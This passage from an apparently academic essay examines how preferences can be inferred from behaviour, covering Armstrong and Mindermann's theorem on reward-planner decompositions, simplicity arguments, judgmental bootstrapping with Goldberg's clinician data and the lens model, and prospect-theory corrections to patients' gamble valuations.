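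The construction in the last row also works on sensible decompositions. For any compatible pair, we can change the sign of every number in R and define a new planner, −p, that changes the sign of its input and then continues as p would. The two changes cancel, so −p(−R) = p(R) = π. If we do this to model A with b = 0.7, salad is worth −9.42 and the burger −7.44. The predicted orders stay the same, but the advice is now to have the burger.

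Opposite goals can explain the same choice even when the person reasons sensibly. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a full house in a poker game against Bob. He can beat her only if he holds two particular cards, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, so the better hand will win the money. She may want the money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. Both explanations make her rational, and in this hand the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other. Most of us would decide between them by watching what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this works, but only because we already assume a great deal about people.

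Armstrong and Mindermann also give a bound on how badly an adviser could do. The regret of a policy is the amount by which its expected reward falls short of the best policy's. For any policy the adviser follows, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible. The result comes from Tom Everitt and colleagues' *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). If R is the reward function with the largest gap in expected reward between the best and worst policies, the adviser's policy falls somewhere in that gap. Its distance from the top is its regret under R, and its distance from the bottom is its regret under −R. The two distances add up to the whole gap, so one of them must be at least half of it.

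At the canteen, where values run from −1 to 1, the gap is 2 per lunch. An adviser who always recommends the same dish could lose all of it, while one who tosses a coin would lose at most 1 on average. So no adviser can do better than a coin toss in the worst case. This standard is very pessimistic because it gives as much weight to bizarre reward functions as to ordinary ones. A reviewer for NIPS (2018), the machine learning conference that published the paper, thought that the bound added little to Everitt's result and that the paper's main contribution was its argument about simplicity.

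### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

Scientists regularly choose between theories that fit the same data. For example, infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, and scientists usually pick a simple one. This preference for simplicity is called Occam's razor, and we might hope it would rule out the absurd planners.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. A million alternating zeros and ones have low complexity because a one-line program can print them, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity because no program much shorter than the record can reproduce it.

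The degenerate pairs are almost as simple as any compatible pair can be. Given the shortest program that encodes a compatible pair, we can run its planner on its reward function to get the policy. We then wrap the policy in a planner that ignores its input, and add a reward function that is zero everywhere. These steps take only a few lines of code, so the "wants nothing" pair is at most a few lines longer than the shortest pair. The "wants what they already order" pair is also short, since it needs only a reward function that checks whether an action matches the policy and a planner that searches for the highest reward. Reversing the signs of a pair adds little more than two minus signs to the program.

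These proofs assume a programming language in which such steps are short. Designing a language that gives the right pair the code "0" and every other pair a code millions of characters long would require already knowing the right pair. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not help either, because a planner that ignores its input takes hardly any longer to run than the policy itself.

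So the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum complexity. To conclude that favouring simplicity misleads us, we also need to know that a sensible pair is not equally close. A sensible pair is one that matches ordinary human judgments about what people want and where they go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann do not prove this claim, but they state it as Conjecture 9 and give three arguments for it.

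Armstrong and Mindermann first argue that biases are detailed. To account for the experiment in which the digits of a social security number changed what students would pay, a sensible pair must specify how strong the effect is for each person and product. They next argue that judgments about bias depend on facts that are not in the policy. In a 1974 study of gambles like Savage's, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A decomposition would therefore contain information about whoever made it. Finally, Armstrong and Mindermann point out that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour and have not found one.

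The NIPS reviewer of an earlier draft objected that the paper assumed the complexity of bias without justifying it, but then found the authors' explanation convincing. A full proof may not be possible, because it would need an exact definition of a sensible pair, and finding that definition would already solve most of the problem.

### The comparison with physics

A critic can reply that the argument would also prevent us from finding the laws of physics. Physicists explain the history of the universe by combining laws with starting conditions, and this split has degenerate versions too. The universe could have started empty, with a "law" that lists everything that happens. Or the starting conditions could contain the whole of history, with a law that does nothing. Each version is only slightly longer than the shortest program that generates the history, yet few people conclude that simplicity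 is useless in physics.

The critic can add that a sensible pair might be the shortest way to generate the policy. Every degenerate pair contains the policy, and the shortest description of it might be "what someone with these wants and these weaknesses would do". A search that started with the shortest programs would then find the sensible pair first and the degenerate pairs slightly later. The first argument for Conjecture 9 does not rule this out, because the policy is also full of detail. The failure to find a simple method so far does not rule it out either, since physicists have not finished their search yet.

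The second argument is harder to dismiss. A sensible pair generates the policy, but it also determines how biased the person is in every situation. It must therefore be longer than the policy's shortest program, unless the facts about bias follow simply from that program. The critic hypothesises that they do. Nobody has shown how they would or proved that they can't, so Conjecture 9 remains open.

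In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong argues that theories with identical predictions are harmless in physics but not when inferring preferences. He imagines a rival to general relativity in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as Einstein's equations require. No observation could favour one theory over the other, but an engineer could use either. Two accounts of a person's preferences can also make identical predictions for ever, but an adviser would act differently depending on which one it used. For example, a comment on the post suggests that an AI system might infer that people who drink coffee do not really want it and drink it by mistake, or that people want heroin, since they would seek more of it after trying it, and that not trying it is their mistake.

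This answer is not quite complete, because physicists also want to know what would have happened under other conditions. A "law" that is just a list of events stays the same when the starting conditions change, so it is a terrible guide to what would follow from a different decision. But physicists can set up many different starting conditions in a laboratory and see how the same laws act on them. We can't run the matching experiment on the diner, because we would have to give them a new set of wants, leave their weaknesses as they were, and watch what they ordered. Even a policy that covers every situation the diner could be in comes from only one planner applied to one set of wants.

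People may also lack anything that corresponds to a reward function. Physicists have good reason to think that the same laws hold whatever the universe's starting conditions, but there is much less reason to think that a person has a single set of values that drives their behaviour. The shortest program for the diner's behaviour might have dozens of parts, none of which is clearly a want or a weakness. Someone would then have to decide which parts an adviser should serve and which to correct. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* therefore treats the split between preferences and irrationality as a stance that an observer takes, and compares it with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we treat things as rational agents when this helps us predict them.

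In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) reach a similar conclusion about goals in general. They discuss a proposal to measure how far a mouse in a maze has the goal of eating cheese by how well its movements match those of an ideal cheese-seeker. But a mouse that runs towards the cheese might want that piece, any piece, or just to stop being hungry. If there is no cheese in the maze, every route is equally good, so wandering at random also counts as ideal cheese-seeking. They conclude that the proposal measures how well a chosen model fits the mouse, not an objective property of the mouse. Some attributions of goals are still better than others, because they predict behaviour much better. But when several predict it equally well, as with the lunches, the choice between them has to be based on something other than the behaviour.

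I think the critic's reply weakens Conjecture 9 but doesn't solve the problem of reversed signs. Under the usual way of turning simplicity into probability, each extra bit of program length halves the probability, so a ten-bit difference would make the sensible pair about 1,000 times as likely as its reversal. But a change of programming language could shift the odds by as much in the other direction. Statisticians, for example, often minimise a loss where economists maximise a utility. In a language built around minimising, the shortest pair might combine a planner that minimises with a table of losses. An adviser who read that table as what the person wants would recommend the worst option every time, and further observations of behaviour would not reveal the error.

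Some experimental evidence also shows the problem. In an interview with Filan (2020), the machine learning researcher Rohin Shah describes training neural networks to infer a planner and a reward function together from simulated human behaviour. Shah notes that neural networks tend to favour simple functions. When the only aim was to match the behaviour, the inferred pairs reproduced it, but acting on the inferred rewards earned about zero on average, the same as acting on a random reward function. The environments were small and artificial, so the result is better as an illustration of the theorem than as a measure of how large the problem would be with real people.

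### Normative assumptions

People work out what others want every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions beyond simplicity, which they call normative assumptions. These are beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and people cannot learn them by observing behaviour. Two examples are "looking virtuous is irrelevant to what the diner should eat" and "people's regrets show which of their choices were mistakes".

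It is unclear how many labelled examples of biases an adviser needs. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, says that the theorem matters in practice but does not mean that we can know nothing about preferences. In his optimistic scenario, a few labelled examples are enough for an algorithm to learn the concept of a bias, and it can then learn the rest from psychology papers and novels. Without those examples, it could treat everything people write as more behaviour to predict. In his pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are too entangled in the brain for a few examples to separate them. He thinks, for instance, that the influence of an arbitrary number on the price someone will pay is formally very similar to a taste. The algorithm would then keep making large errors on cases unlike those that people had labelled.

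Armstrong and Mindermann present their theorem as an instance of David Hume's is-ought problem. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume complained that writers on morality move from what is the case to what ought to be the case without explaining the step. In their comparison, behaviour is what is, and the reward function is what ought to be. I think this comparison conflates two problems. Whether the diner wants salad may be an ordinary fact that their orders don't reveal but other evidence might. Hume's problem arises when an adviser decides that this want, rather than the craving at the counter, should guide the advice. The adviser would still have to make that decision even with complete knowledge of the diner's mind.

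Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) contains a closer parallel. Kripke imagines someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 and who now answers that 68 + 57 is 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant "quus", which gives the same results as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All their past sums fit both functions. The person's disposition to say 125 does not settle which one they meant, because people are also disposed to make mistakes, such as forgetting to carry a digit. If their dispositions determined what they meant, those answers would be correct for some unusual function, and nobody could ever add wrongly. We must already know which function the person meant before we can call an answer a mistake.

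A complete list of someone's dispositions to answer sums is a policy, and the function they mean corresponds to their preferences. Kripke also considers counting only the answers people would give under ideal conditions. He objects that we could not describe those conditions without presupposing what the person means. We met much the same difficulty with Harsanyi's true preferences.

Philosophers still disagree about whether Kripke's sceptic can be answered. David Lewis, in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), argued that addition is a more natural function to mean than "quus", and that interpreters should avoid attributing bizarre desires to people without reason. Lewis's approach would probably rule out the diner who always picks the worst option. It helps much less in choosing between models A and B, because wanting a healthy lunch and wanting a burger are both natural.

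### What narrower models can identify

The theorem allows every possible planner. An analyst who assumes more about how people choose can learn more from what they do, though sometimes surprisingly little. Paul Heidhues and Philipp Strack give an example in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices* (2021). A person must complete a task by a deadline and may have present bias. The net benefit of doing the task is drawn independently each day from a fixed distribution. The analyst does not know this distribution and sees only when people finish.

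Heidhues and Strack proved that, among people who have not yet finished a task, the chance of finishing on a given day never falls as the deadline approaches. Conversely, they proved that any pattern in which this chance never falls is compatible with any degree of present bias, given a suitable distribution of benefits, as long as people foresee their future bias either completely or not at all. A last-minute rush therefore does not show that people are procrastinating against their own interests.

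An invented example shows how this can happen. Ana and Ben each have two days to fill in a form, and face a penalty of 10 later if they don't. For both, the effort required is low on 30 percent of days, medium on 30 percent and high on 40 percent. Ana has no present bias, while Ben counts anything in the future at half its value.

| | b | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
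| Ana | 1 | 1 | 8 | 12 |
| Ben | 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 8 |

On the second day, Ana fills in the form if the effort is below 10, so she does it on low and medium days. On the first day, she expects an average effort or penalty of 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.4 × 10 = 6.7 if she waits, so she fills it in only if the effort is low. On the second day, Ben counts the penalty as 5, so he also fills in the form on low and medium days. On the first day, the average effort or penalty from waiting is 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.5 for him. He counts this as 2.75, so he too fills in the form only if the effort is low.

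Both therefore have a 30 percent chance of finishing on the first day and, if they haven't finished by then, a 60 percent chance of finishing on the second. Yet they need different advice. If the form takes medium effort on the first day, Ana is right to wait, because doing it would cost her 8 and waiting costs 6.7. Ben should do it at once, because it would cost him 4 and waiting costs 5.5. We can't tell from records of when they finish which of them we are advising. Heidhues and Strack show that the analyst can limit the range of possible present bias by also observing how people value continuing with the task undone.

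We can infer more from behaviour if we make stronger assumptions. If we assume that a person always chooses optimally, observing them in every possible environment identifies their reward function except for its zero point and unit, a result Armstrong and Mindermann attribute to Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh. The zero point and unit don't affect how options rank, so the advice would be fully determined. But because we assumed that the person already chooses optimally, we could only advise them to keep choosing as they do.

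A slightly weaker assumption is that the diner follows the logit rule with one fixed value for each dish. This implies that they order salad equally often in both frames, which they don't.

Model A has a more useful structure, and a further experiment could determine its b. Suppose the canteen adds a free dessert to the salad. The diner will eat the dessert at lunch, so at the counter it adds its full value D to the log-odds of choosing the salad. A day ahead it adds only bD. If the log-odds rise by 1 at the counter and by 0.7 a day ahead, then b is 0.7. In model B the dessert would add the same amount in both frames, so the experiment also separates the two models. With a rise of 1 at the counter, the share of salads chosen there would go from 30 to 54 percent in either model. The share chosen a day ahead would go from 80 to 89 percent in model A and to 92 percent in model B. A hundred lunches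 would be too few to distinguish 89 percent from 92 reliably, but several thousand would be enough.

Even then, a small change would make model B fit the data. Suppose the diner orders a little more carelessly a day ahead, when lunch seems less pressing. Under the logit rule, this multiplies all differences in value by a smaller number in that frame. If the number is 0.7, the dessert adds 0.7 a day ahead without any present bias. Raising the bonus for looking virtuous from 2.233 to 2.827 restores the original 80 percent, since 0.7 × (2.827 − 0.847) = 1.386. Model B then fits every order in the experiment, with and without the dessert, and still leads us to recommend the burger. To rule it out, we would have to assume that the diner is equally careful in both frames, or measure how careful they are in some other way.

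## Removing random error from a model of a person's judgments

The competing models of the diner disagree about which influences are biases. An adviser can avoid that question by assuming that the only flaw in a person's judgment is random error. The adviser fits a model to the person's own past judgments, throws away whatever the model leaves unexplained, and tells the person to follow the model. Psychologists call this judgmental bootstrapping. (Statisticians use "bootstrapping" for an unrelated way of resampling data.)

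Suppose an admissions officer has scored several hundred applicants to a college. The adviser lists what the officer knew about each one, such as test results and school grades, and uses linear regression to find the weights on these facts that best reproduce the scores. The part of each score that the weights fail to reproduce is the residual. For the next applicant, the adviser applies the weights and ignores how the officer feels that day. The forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong (2001), in *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, reports that three studies used the same procedure to improve companies' production decisions. (He is not the Armstrong who worked on the theorem about planners.)

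The adviser can use this method without knowing how the applicants did at college. That makes it attractive for advice about what people want, where there may be no outcome to check. But researchers needed outcomes to test whether the method works, so nearly all the evidence comes from judgments of fact.

### Clinicians and models of clinicians

The best-known test is Goldberg's *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970). Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had each judged 861 psychiatric patients on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. They saw only the patients' profiles on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. Hospitals had already diagnosed each patient as psychotic or neurotic. Clinicians at the time believed that this diagnosis depended on complicated patterns across the questionnaire's scales, so a weighted sum of 11 scale scores looked like a poor substitute for their judgment.

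Goldberg fitted such a sum to each clinician's ratings, without using the diagnoses. He then measured validity, the correlation between a set of ratings and the actual diagnoses, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

| Source of the ratings | Validity |
|---|---|
| Typical clinician | 0.28 |
| Typical model of a clinician | 0.31 |
| Average of all 29 clinicians' ratings | 0.35 |
| Most accurate clinician | 0.39 |
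| Most accurate model of a clinician | 0.43 |
| Regression fitted to the diagnoses themselves | 0.46 |

Twenty-five of the 29 models were more accurate than the clinicians they were based on. When Goldberg fitted each model to about 86 patients and tested it on the other 775, 21 of the 29 still did better.

The gains were small, though, and averaging the clinicians' ratings helped more than modelling one clinician. Modelling the average did not improve it further, presumably because averaging had already cancelled most of the random error. An adviser who can ask many competent judges may therefore not need a model. Averaging is less useful for questions of taste, such as what to have for lunch, because the average of many people's preferences may not match any one person's.

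### The lens model equation

A model built entirely from someone's judgments can be more accurate than that person, and an equation that Ledyard Tucker published in 1964 shows when. It belongs to the psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model, in which people judge something they can't observe, such as an illness, through a set of cues that they can, such as test scores. The equation has four terms:

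- **Re** is how well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts the outcome.
- **Rs** is how well a weighted sum of the cues predicts the person's judgments. Psychologists usually call it consistency.
- **G** is the correlation between those two weighted sums. It is high when the person gives the cues roughly the right relative weights.
- **C** is the correlation between the two residuals. It is positive when the person's departures from their own weighted sum contain some truth about the outcome.

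To derive the equation, we put the judgments and the outcomes on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Regression splits each into a weighted sum of the cues and a residual:

judgment = Rs·j + √(1 − Rs²)·u

outcome = Re·e + √(1 − Re²)·v

Here j and e are the weighted sums and u and v are the residuals, all rescaled to standard deviation 1. Correlating the judgment with the outcome gives four products. Two of them are zero, because a regression residual is uncorrelated with every weighted sum of the same cues. The other two give

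accuracy of the person = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

The model's judgment is j alone, so Rs becomes 1 and the second term disappears:

accuracy of the model = G·Re

Suppose Re is 0.6, Rs is 0.7, G is 0.8 and C is 0.1. The person's accuracy is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.714 = 0.336 + 0.057, or about 0.39. The model's accuracy is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The model gains 0.144 by applying the weights consistently and loses 0.057 by leaving out the knowledge in the residual.

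The name "consistency" is slightly misleading, because a clinician who always applied the same complicated rule would be perfectly consistent and still have an Rs below 1 if no weighted sum could reproduce the rule. The residual therefore contains random error, but also information the model was never given and complicated uses of the cues, both of which may be worth keeping. Using the clinicians' average values from Goldberg's data in the equation, departing from the weighted sum lowered their accuracy by about 0.07 and the knowledge in those departures raised it by nearly 0.05, so the models were only about 0.03 more accurate than the clinicians.

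A linear model of a person's judgments can be more accurate than the person even when the correct rule is not linear. Goldberg describes a 1961 study by Douwe Yntema and Warren Torgerson, who trained people to judge shapes by a rule in which the effect of size, shape and colour depended on their combination. By the end of training, one participant's judgments correlated at 0.84 with the right answers. A linear model of those judgments correlated at 0.89, although it could not represent the rule.

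### When the person knows more than the model

In the worked example, the person would be more accurate than the model if C were above about 0.25. At C = 0.4, the person would score 0.56 and the model would still score 0.48.

Goldberg's patients came from seven hospitals and clinics, and in one group of 181 the clinicians did better than their models. The typical clinician had a validity of 0.20 and the typical model 0.13. The clinicians' C in that group was 0.19, more than twice its value across all patients. The clinicians also weighted the scores poorly there (G was 0.24), so their models had little of value to preserve. The clinicians had only the profiles, so the knowledge that the models missed must have come from the way the clinicians combined the scores.

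People often know more about a case than its profile contains. In the classic example from Paul Meehl, who collected Goldberg's data, a formula predicts a man's trips to the cinema, but someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore it. Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, accept that experts sometimes notice such exceptions, but argue that they are rare by definition and that people see them where they don't exist.

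Camerer (1981), in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, combined the equation with results from many studies and concluded that bootstrapping improves judgments slightly under almost any realistic conditions. He therefore thought people could apply it "blindly" where no outcomes are available. Armstrong's later count is a little less favourable. The model was more accurate than the person in eight of 11 comparisons, less accurate in one and equally accurate in two.

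In *Determinants of linear judgment*, Karelaia and Hogarth (2007) analysed 259 sets of judgments from 78 papers, almost 320,000 judgments. (The published version, from 2008, covers 249 sets.) On average, people's judgments had a correlation of 0.55 with the outcome, and models of those people had a correlation of 0.64. The data probably make the models look better than they are, because most of the judgments came from laboratory tasks and because Karelaia and Hogarth often set C to zero when a paper did not report it. They also calculated the models' accuracy from the equation, without testing the models on new cases. The models' advantage was smaller when people had expertise, had a chance to learn, or had to work out the cues for themselves.

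The advantage is indeed smaller in realistic tasks. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) left out studies in which people received feedback and kept 52 tasks that resembled real decisions, such as diagnosing heart disease and forecasting sales. The models did better than the people in 42 of them, and their average advantage was 0.07. The advantage was 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts, with a 95 percent confidence interval for experts of −0.07 to 0.10. Correcting a subset of the data for measurement error and similar problems raised the overall estimate to 0.23, but anyone using the method would have to work with uncorrected measurements.

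Some of the exceptions were large. Clinicians beat their models by 0.14 to 0.17 in accuracy when they estimated people's IQ from summaries of those people's responses to Rorschach inkblots. Students who did the same task beat their models by 0.19, so the advantage probably did not come from clinical experience.

Bootstrapping usually helps a little, but an expert with good private information has reason to decline it. Camerer's word "blindly" seems too strong for such an expert.

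### How little the weights may matter

Experiments with random weights make it doubtful that the models succeed because regression finds a person's real expertise underneath the random error. Yu and Kuncel used records of 847 candidates for management jobs at two companies. Psychologists with doctorates had rated each candidate on seven dimensions, such as leadership and communication, then combined these scores into an overall rating. Yu and Kuncel compared how well the overall ratings and simple formulas applied to the same seven scores predicted supervisors' later ratings of job performance. For the formulas with random weights, they drew positive weights at random 10,000 times.

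| Correlation with job performance | Company A | Company B, first sample | Company B, second sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| New random weights for each candidate (average) | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| One set of random weights for all candidates (average) | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Equal weights | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Weights fitted to job performance | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

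A single set of random weights did better than the psychologists in 77 percent of the draws at Company A and in every draw at Company B. The psychologists lost more accuracy by being inconsistent than they gained from knowing what matters in a manager. Some of this inconsistency was probably disagreement between psychologists, because each sample pools ratings from 23 to 30 of them. A single psychologist following one private rule might have looked much better.

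Robyn Dawes argued in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (1979) that even linear models with crude weights, such as equal ones, predict numerical outcomes better than clinical intuition does. So if a model of a person predicts well, that is weak evidence that its weights are right, or even close.

Errors in the model's weights matter little in hiring, because a candidate who scores well on one dimension often scores well on the others, so most sets of positive weights produce similar rankings. In many personal choices, they can change which option ranks first. Among flats at the same rent, for example, the larger ones tend to be further from the centre, so changing the weights on size and location can reverse the order. An adviser then needs the person's own weights, and success at predicting job performance or psychosis does not show that bootstrapping recovers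 them.

### The predicted judge

Bail decisions are a higher-stakes test, and the judges being modelled also have a lot of private information. A judge in New York City decides whether a defendant can go home before trial, mainly by assessing the risk that the defendant won't return to court. The judge sees the defendant in person, while a model has only the case file.

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues trained an algorithm to predict the judges' own decisions from the case files, then compared the choices of this "predicted judge" with those of the real judges. The comparison is harder than Goldberg's because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so the study had to rely on differences between lenient and strict judges. The predicted judge did better, and the researchers concluded that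 "the costs of inconsistency outweigh the gains from private information".

They also pointed out that the judges' departures from the model need not be random in the ordinary sense. A judge may be in a bad mood, or may give too much weight to a defendant's appearance. The effect of appearance could be quite systematic, but a model without information about appearance can't reproduce it case by case. Bootstrapping can therefore remove some biases by accident, if they depend on something that the adviser left out of the model and that is unrelated to what the adviser included.

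### Errors that the model keeps

Bootstrapping leaves G unchanged. In the worked example, perfect weights would give an accuracy of 0.6. The model falls 0.12 short, at 0.48, because it copies the person's wrong weights. The shortfall was larger in Goldberg's study, where the typical clinician had a validity of 0.28, the typical model 0.31, and a regression on the actual diagnoses 0.46. Goldberg quotes Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser, who warned in 1965 that if judges share a misconception about a piece of information, a model of the judges will weigh it wrongly too.

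Some errors also don't affect correlations. A clinician who rates every patient two steps too high would have the same validity if every rating were two steps lower, and a model of that clinician will also rate patients two steps too high.

Removing random error can even produce more mistakes when the judgment is a yes or a no. Suppose umpires wrongly call a strike on 70 percent of pitches that pass just outside the rulebook zone. An algorithm that always makes their more common call will get all of those pitches wrong. On pitches that umpires usually get right, the same algorithm will correct their occasional mistakes. Whether it makes fewer mistakes overall depends on how many pitches of each kind there are.

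Kleinberg and colleagues find the same difficulty in medicine. Developers of algorithms that read X-rays usually train them on radiologists' diagnoses, because the patient's true condition is seldom known. But errors may be up to 25 percent more common at the end of a radiologist's shift than at the start. Radiologists may also neglect how common a condition is, or feel that a positive X-ray is "due" after several negative ones. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that an algorithm trained on the diagnoses will automate all these biases. They know of no such algorithm that accounts for fatigue, and developers typically don't record how long the radiologist had been working.

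"All" is probably an overstatement, as an invented example with two fractures shows. Radiologists read half of the X-rays when rested and half when tired. The algorithm has no information about which are which, and it gives the more common reading.

| | Found when rested | Found when tired | Average | Algorithm's reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear fracture | 95% | 80% | 87.5% | Fracture |
| Faint fracture | 60% | 30% | 45% | No fracture |

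The algorithm finds every clear fracture, including those a tired radiologist would have missed, but it misses every faint one, even though rested radiologists find most of them. The radiologist's feeling that a positive X-ray is due should mostly average out, because it depends on the order of the X-rays, which the algorithm isn't given. The algorithm will still reproduce the radiologist's neglect of how common a condition is, because that error affects how the radiologist reads every image.

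If the developers recorded the length of each shift and gave it to the algorithm, the algorithm would predict the radiologists' judgments better, but it would also learn to miss more fractures in the evening. To benefit from the extra data, the developers would have to tell it to read every X-ray as if the radiologist were rested. They would first have to decide that fatigue is a bias, which is easy here because nobody thinks doctors read X-rays more accurately when they are tired.

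### Bootstrapping the lunches

The same procedure turns the diner's 200 orders into advice. A model that includes the time of ordering treats exceptions to the diner's usual choice at each time as random error, so it recommends salad for every advance order and a burger for every order at the counter. Following this advice would have changed 50 of the 200 lunches: the 20 burgers ordered in advance and the 30 salads ordered at the counter.

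Those 50 exceptions may not have been errors. The diner might have chosen the salads at the counter on days when they had eaten a large breakfast, which the model leaves out. For Goldberg's clinicians, C measures how well such departures from the model track the truth. For the diner, we can't calculate C or G without a measure of which lunch was better each day, such as experienced utility. Without one, the adviser has to rely on the record of bootstrapping in other tasks. That record may not apply to the diner, because few clinicians know as much about their patients as the diner knows about their own appetite.

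Even if all 50 exceptions were slips, the advice would still be salad in one frame and a burger in the other. Removing random error widens the difference between the frames from 50 percentage points to 100, because that difference is the most regular feature of the diner's behaviour. A model that left out the time of ordering would recommend the same dish every day, but only because it pooled the orders from both frames. To recommend one dish for a better reason, the adviser has to say which frame distorts the diner's choices, and by how much.

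## Subtracting named biases with an explicit model

Bootstrapping keeps any bias that regularly affects a person's choices. To remove a bias, an adviser has to name it and build it into the choice model. The model has parameters for what the person wants, such as the value of each dish, and separate parameters for the biases. The adviser fits all of them to the person's choices, sets the bias parameters to the values they would have in someone without the biases, and recommends the option that ranks highest under the fitted preferences. For example, Model A of the diner predicts mostly burgers at the counter with b at 0.7, but favours salad with b set to 1.

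### A patient's gamble

Doctors and health economists sometimes need to put a number on how bad it is to live with a condition, and one way is to ask patients about gambles. Suppose a patient is indifferent between living with a condition and having a treatment with a 90 percent chance of full health and a 10 percent chance of death. If full health has utility 1 and death has utility 0, the treatment has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90. Under expected utility theory, living with the condition must then also have a utility of 0.90.

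This calculation assumes that the patient weighs chances as the theory requires, and people often don't. The best-known account of what they do instead is prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979 and revised in 1992. It includes probability weighting, which means that people act as if small probabilities were larger than they are and large ones smaller. It also includes loss aversion, which means that people compare outcomes with a reference point, usually their present situation, and give losses more weight than gains of the same size. *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility* (Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker, 2001) proposed using prospect theory to work out what people want and expected utility theory to advise them.

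Tversky and Kahneman's formula for the weight of a probability p is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

When γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. Their estimate for gains was 0.61. For the patient, 0.9^0.61 is 0.938 and 0.1^0.61 is 0.245, so

w(0.9) = 0.938 / (0.938 + 0.245)^(1/0.61) = 0.938 / 1.318 = 0.71

The patient treats a 90 percent chance of health as if it were 71 percent, so being indifferent means that the condition is worth 0.71.

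That step counts every outcome as a gain over death. The patient may instead compare the outcomes with their present condition, whose utility we can call U. The treatment then offers a gain of 1 − U and threatens a loss of U. Tversky and Kahneman estimated that losses count 2.25 times as much as gains, and that γ is 0.69 for losses, which gives a 10 percent chance of loss a weight of 0.170. The patient is indifferent when the gain and the loss balance:

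0.712 × (1 − U) = 2.25 × 0.170 × U

0.712 = 1.095 × U

U = 0.65

Suppose a surgeon offers an operation with an 80 percent chance of full health and a 20 percent chance of death. Its expected utility is 0.80.

| What the adviser corrects for | Value of the condition | Advice on the operation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 | Refuse |
| Probability weighting | 0.71 | Accept |
| Probability weighting and loss aversion | 0.65 | Accept |

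A patient who needs a 90 percent chance of success before they will gamble would refuse this operation if asked. The model with probability weighting predicts that refusal, because w(0.8) is 0.61, which is less than the 0.71 that the condition is worth. An adviser who uses the model to recommend the operation is therefore telling the patient to take a risk of death that the patient has more or less said they don't want. However, Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and L’Haridon (2008) warn that measuring people's utilities with a theory that poorly describes how they choose leads to recommendations that are not in their best interests.

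The advice also depends on numbers that nobody has measured for this patient. Tversky and Kahneman's estimates are medians from 25 graduate students who valued gambles over money. If the patient's γ were 0.8, correcting for probability weighting alone would put the condition at 0.84, and the adviser should recommend against the operation. If the patient compared outcomes with their present condition but gave losses no extra weight, the condition would be worth 0.81, and the adviser should still recommend against it, though only narrowly. Some people may not use such a reference point. Harrison and Swarthout (2016), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, found that most of the students in their experiments treated a loss as just a way of describing the payment and considered the net amount they would end up with. For a patient like that, 0.71 is a better estimate than 0.65.

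Bleichrodt and colleagues call their figures for the biases speculative, and recommend the corrected utilities only when the adviser can't go through the inconsistencies with the person. They tested the correction by measuring utilities in two ways. One was the method above, in which the person names a probability. In the other, the probability is fixed and the person names the certain outcome that would be just as good as the gamble. The two methods should give the same utilities if expected utility theory describes people correctly. They gave different utilities, and the correction removed the difference.

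That is good evidence that the correction captures whatever made the two methods disagree. But the correction would not remove a distortion that affected both methods equally. The test also included only 48 people and used the same correction parameters for all of them, even though their answers varied widely (from 10 to 90 percent on one of the probability questions).

Bhattacharya and Makiranta (2026), in *Discrete Choice under Congestion*, estimate the distortion from the choices themselves. They study 25,325 applicants to the University of Cambridge, who each apply through one college and are less likely to get an offer if many others choose the same one. They prove that, in a simple version of their model, differences in the true chance of success across colleges or years are enough to separate what applicants want from how they distort those chances. They can then ask how much applicants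 would gain from accurate information.

The distortion is easier to call a bias in this case, because an applicant who believes that a 20 percent chance is 30 percent has made a factual mistake and would presumably want to know. The patient, by contrast, may fully understand that 10 people in 100 die.

### Ignorance and temptation

False beliefs and biases can produce the same behaviour, so an adviser may need to infer both at once. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built an early model that does this. Its agents walk around a small grid of streets with two branches of a doughnut shop, a vegetarian café and a noodle shop. Each agent has a value for every place, beliefs about which places are open, a rate at which it discounts the future, and a degree of randomness in its actions. Given a route, the model uses Bayes' rule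 to work out the probability of each combination:

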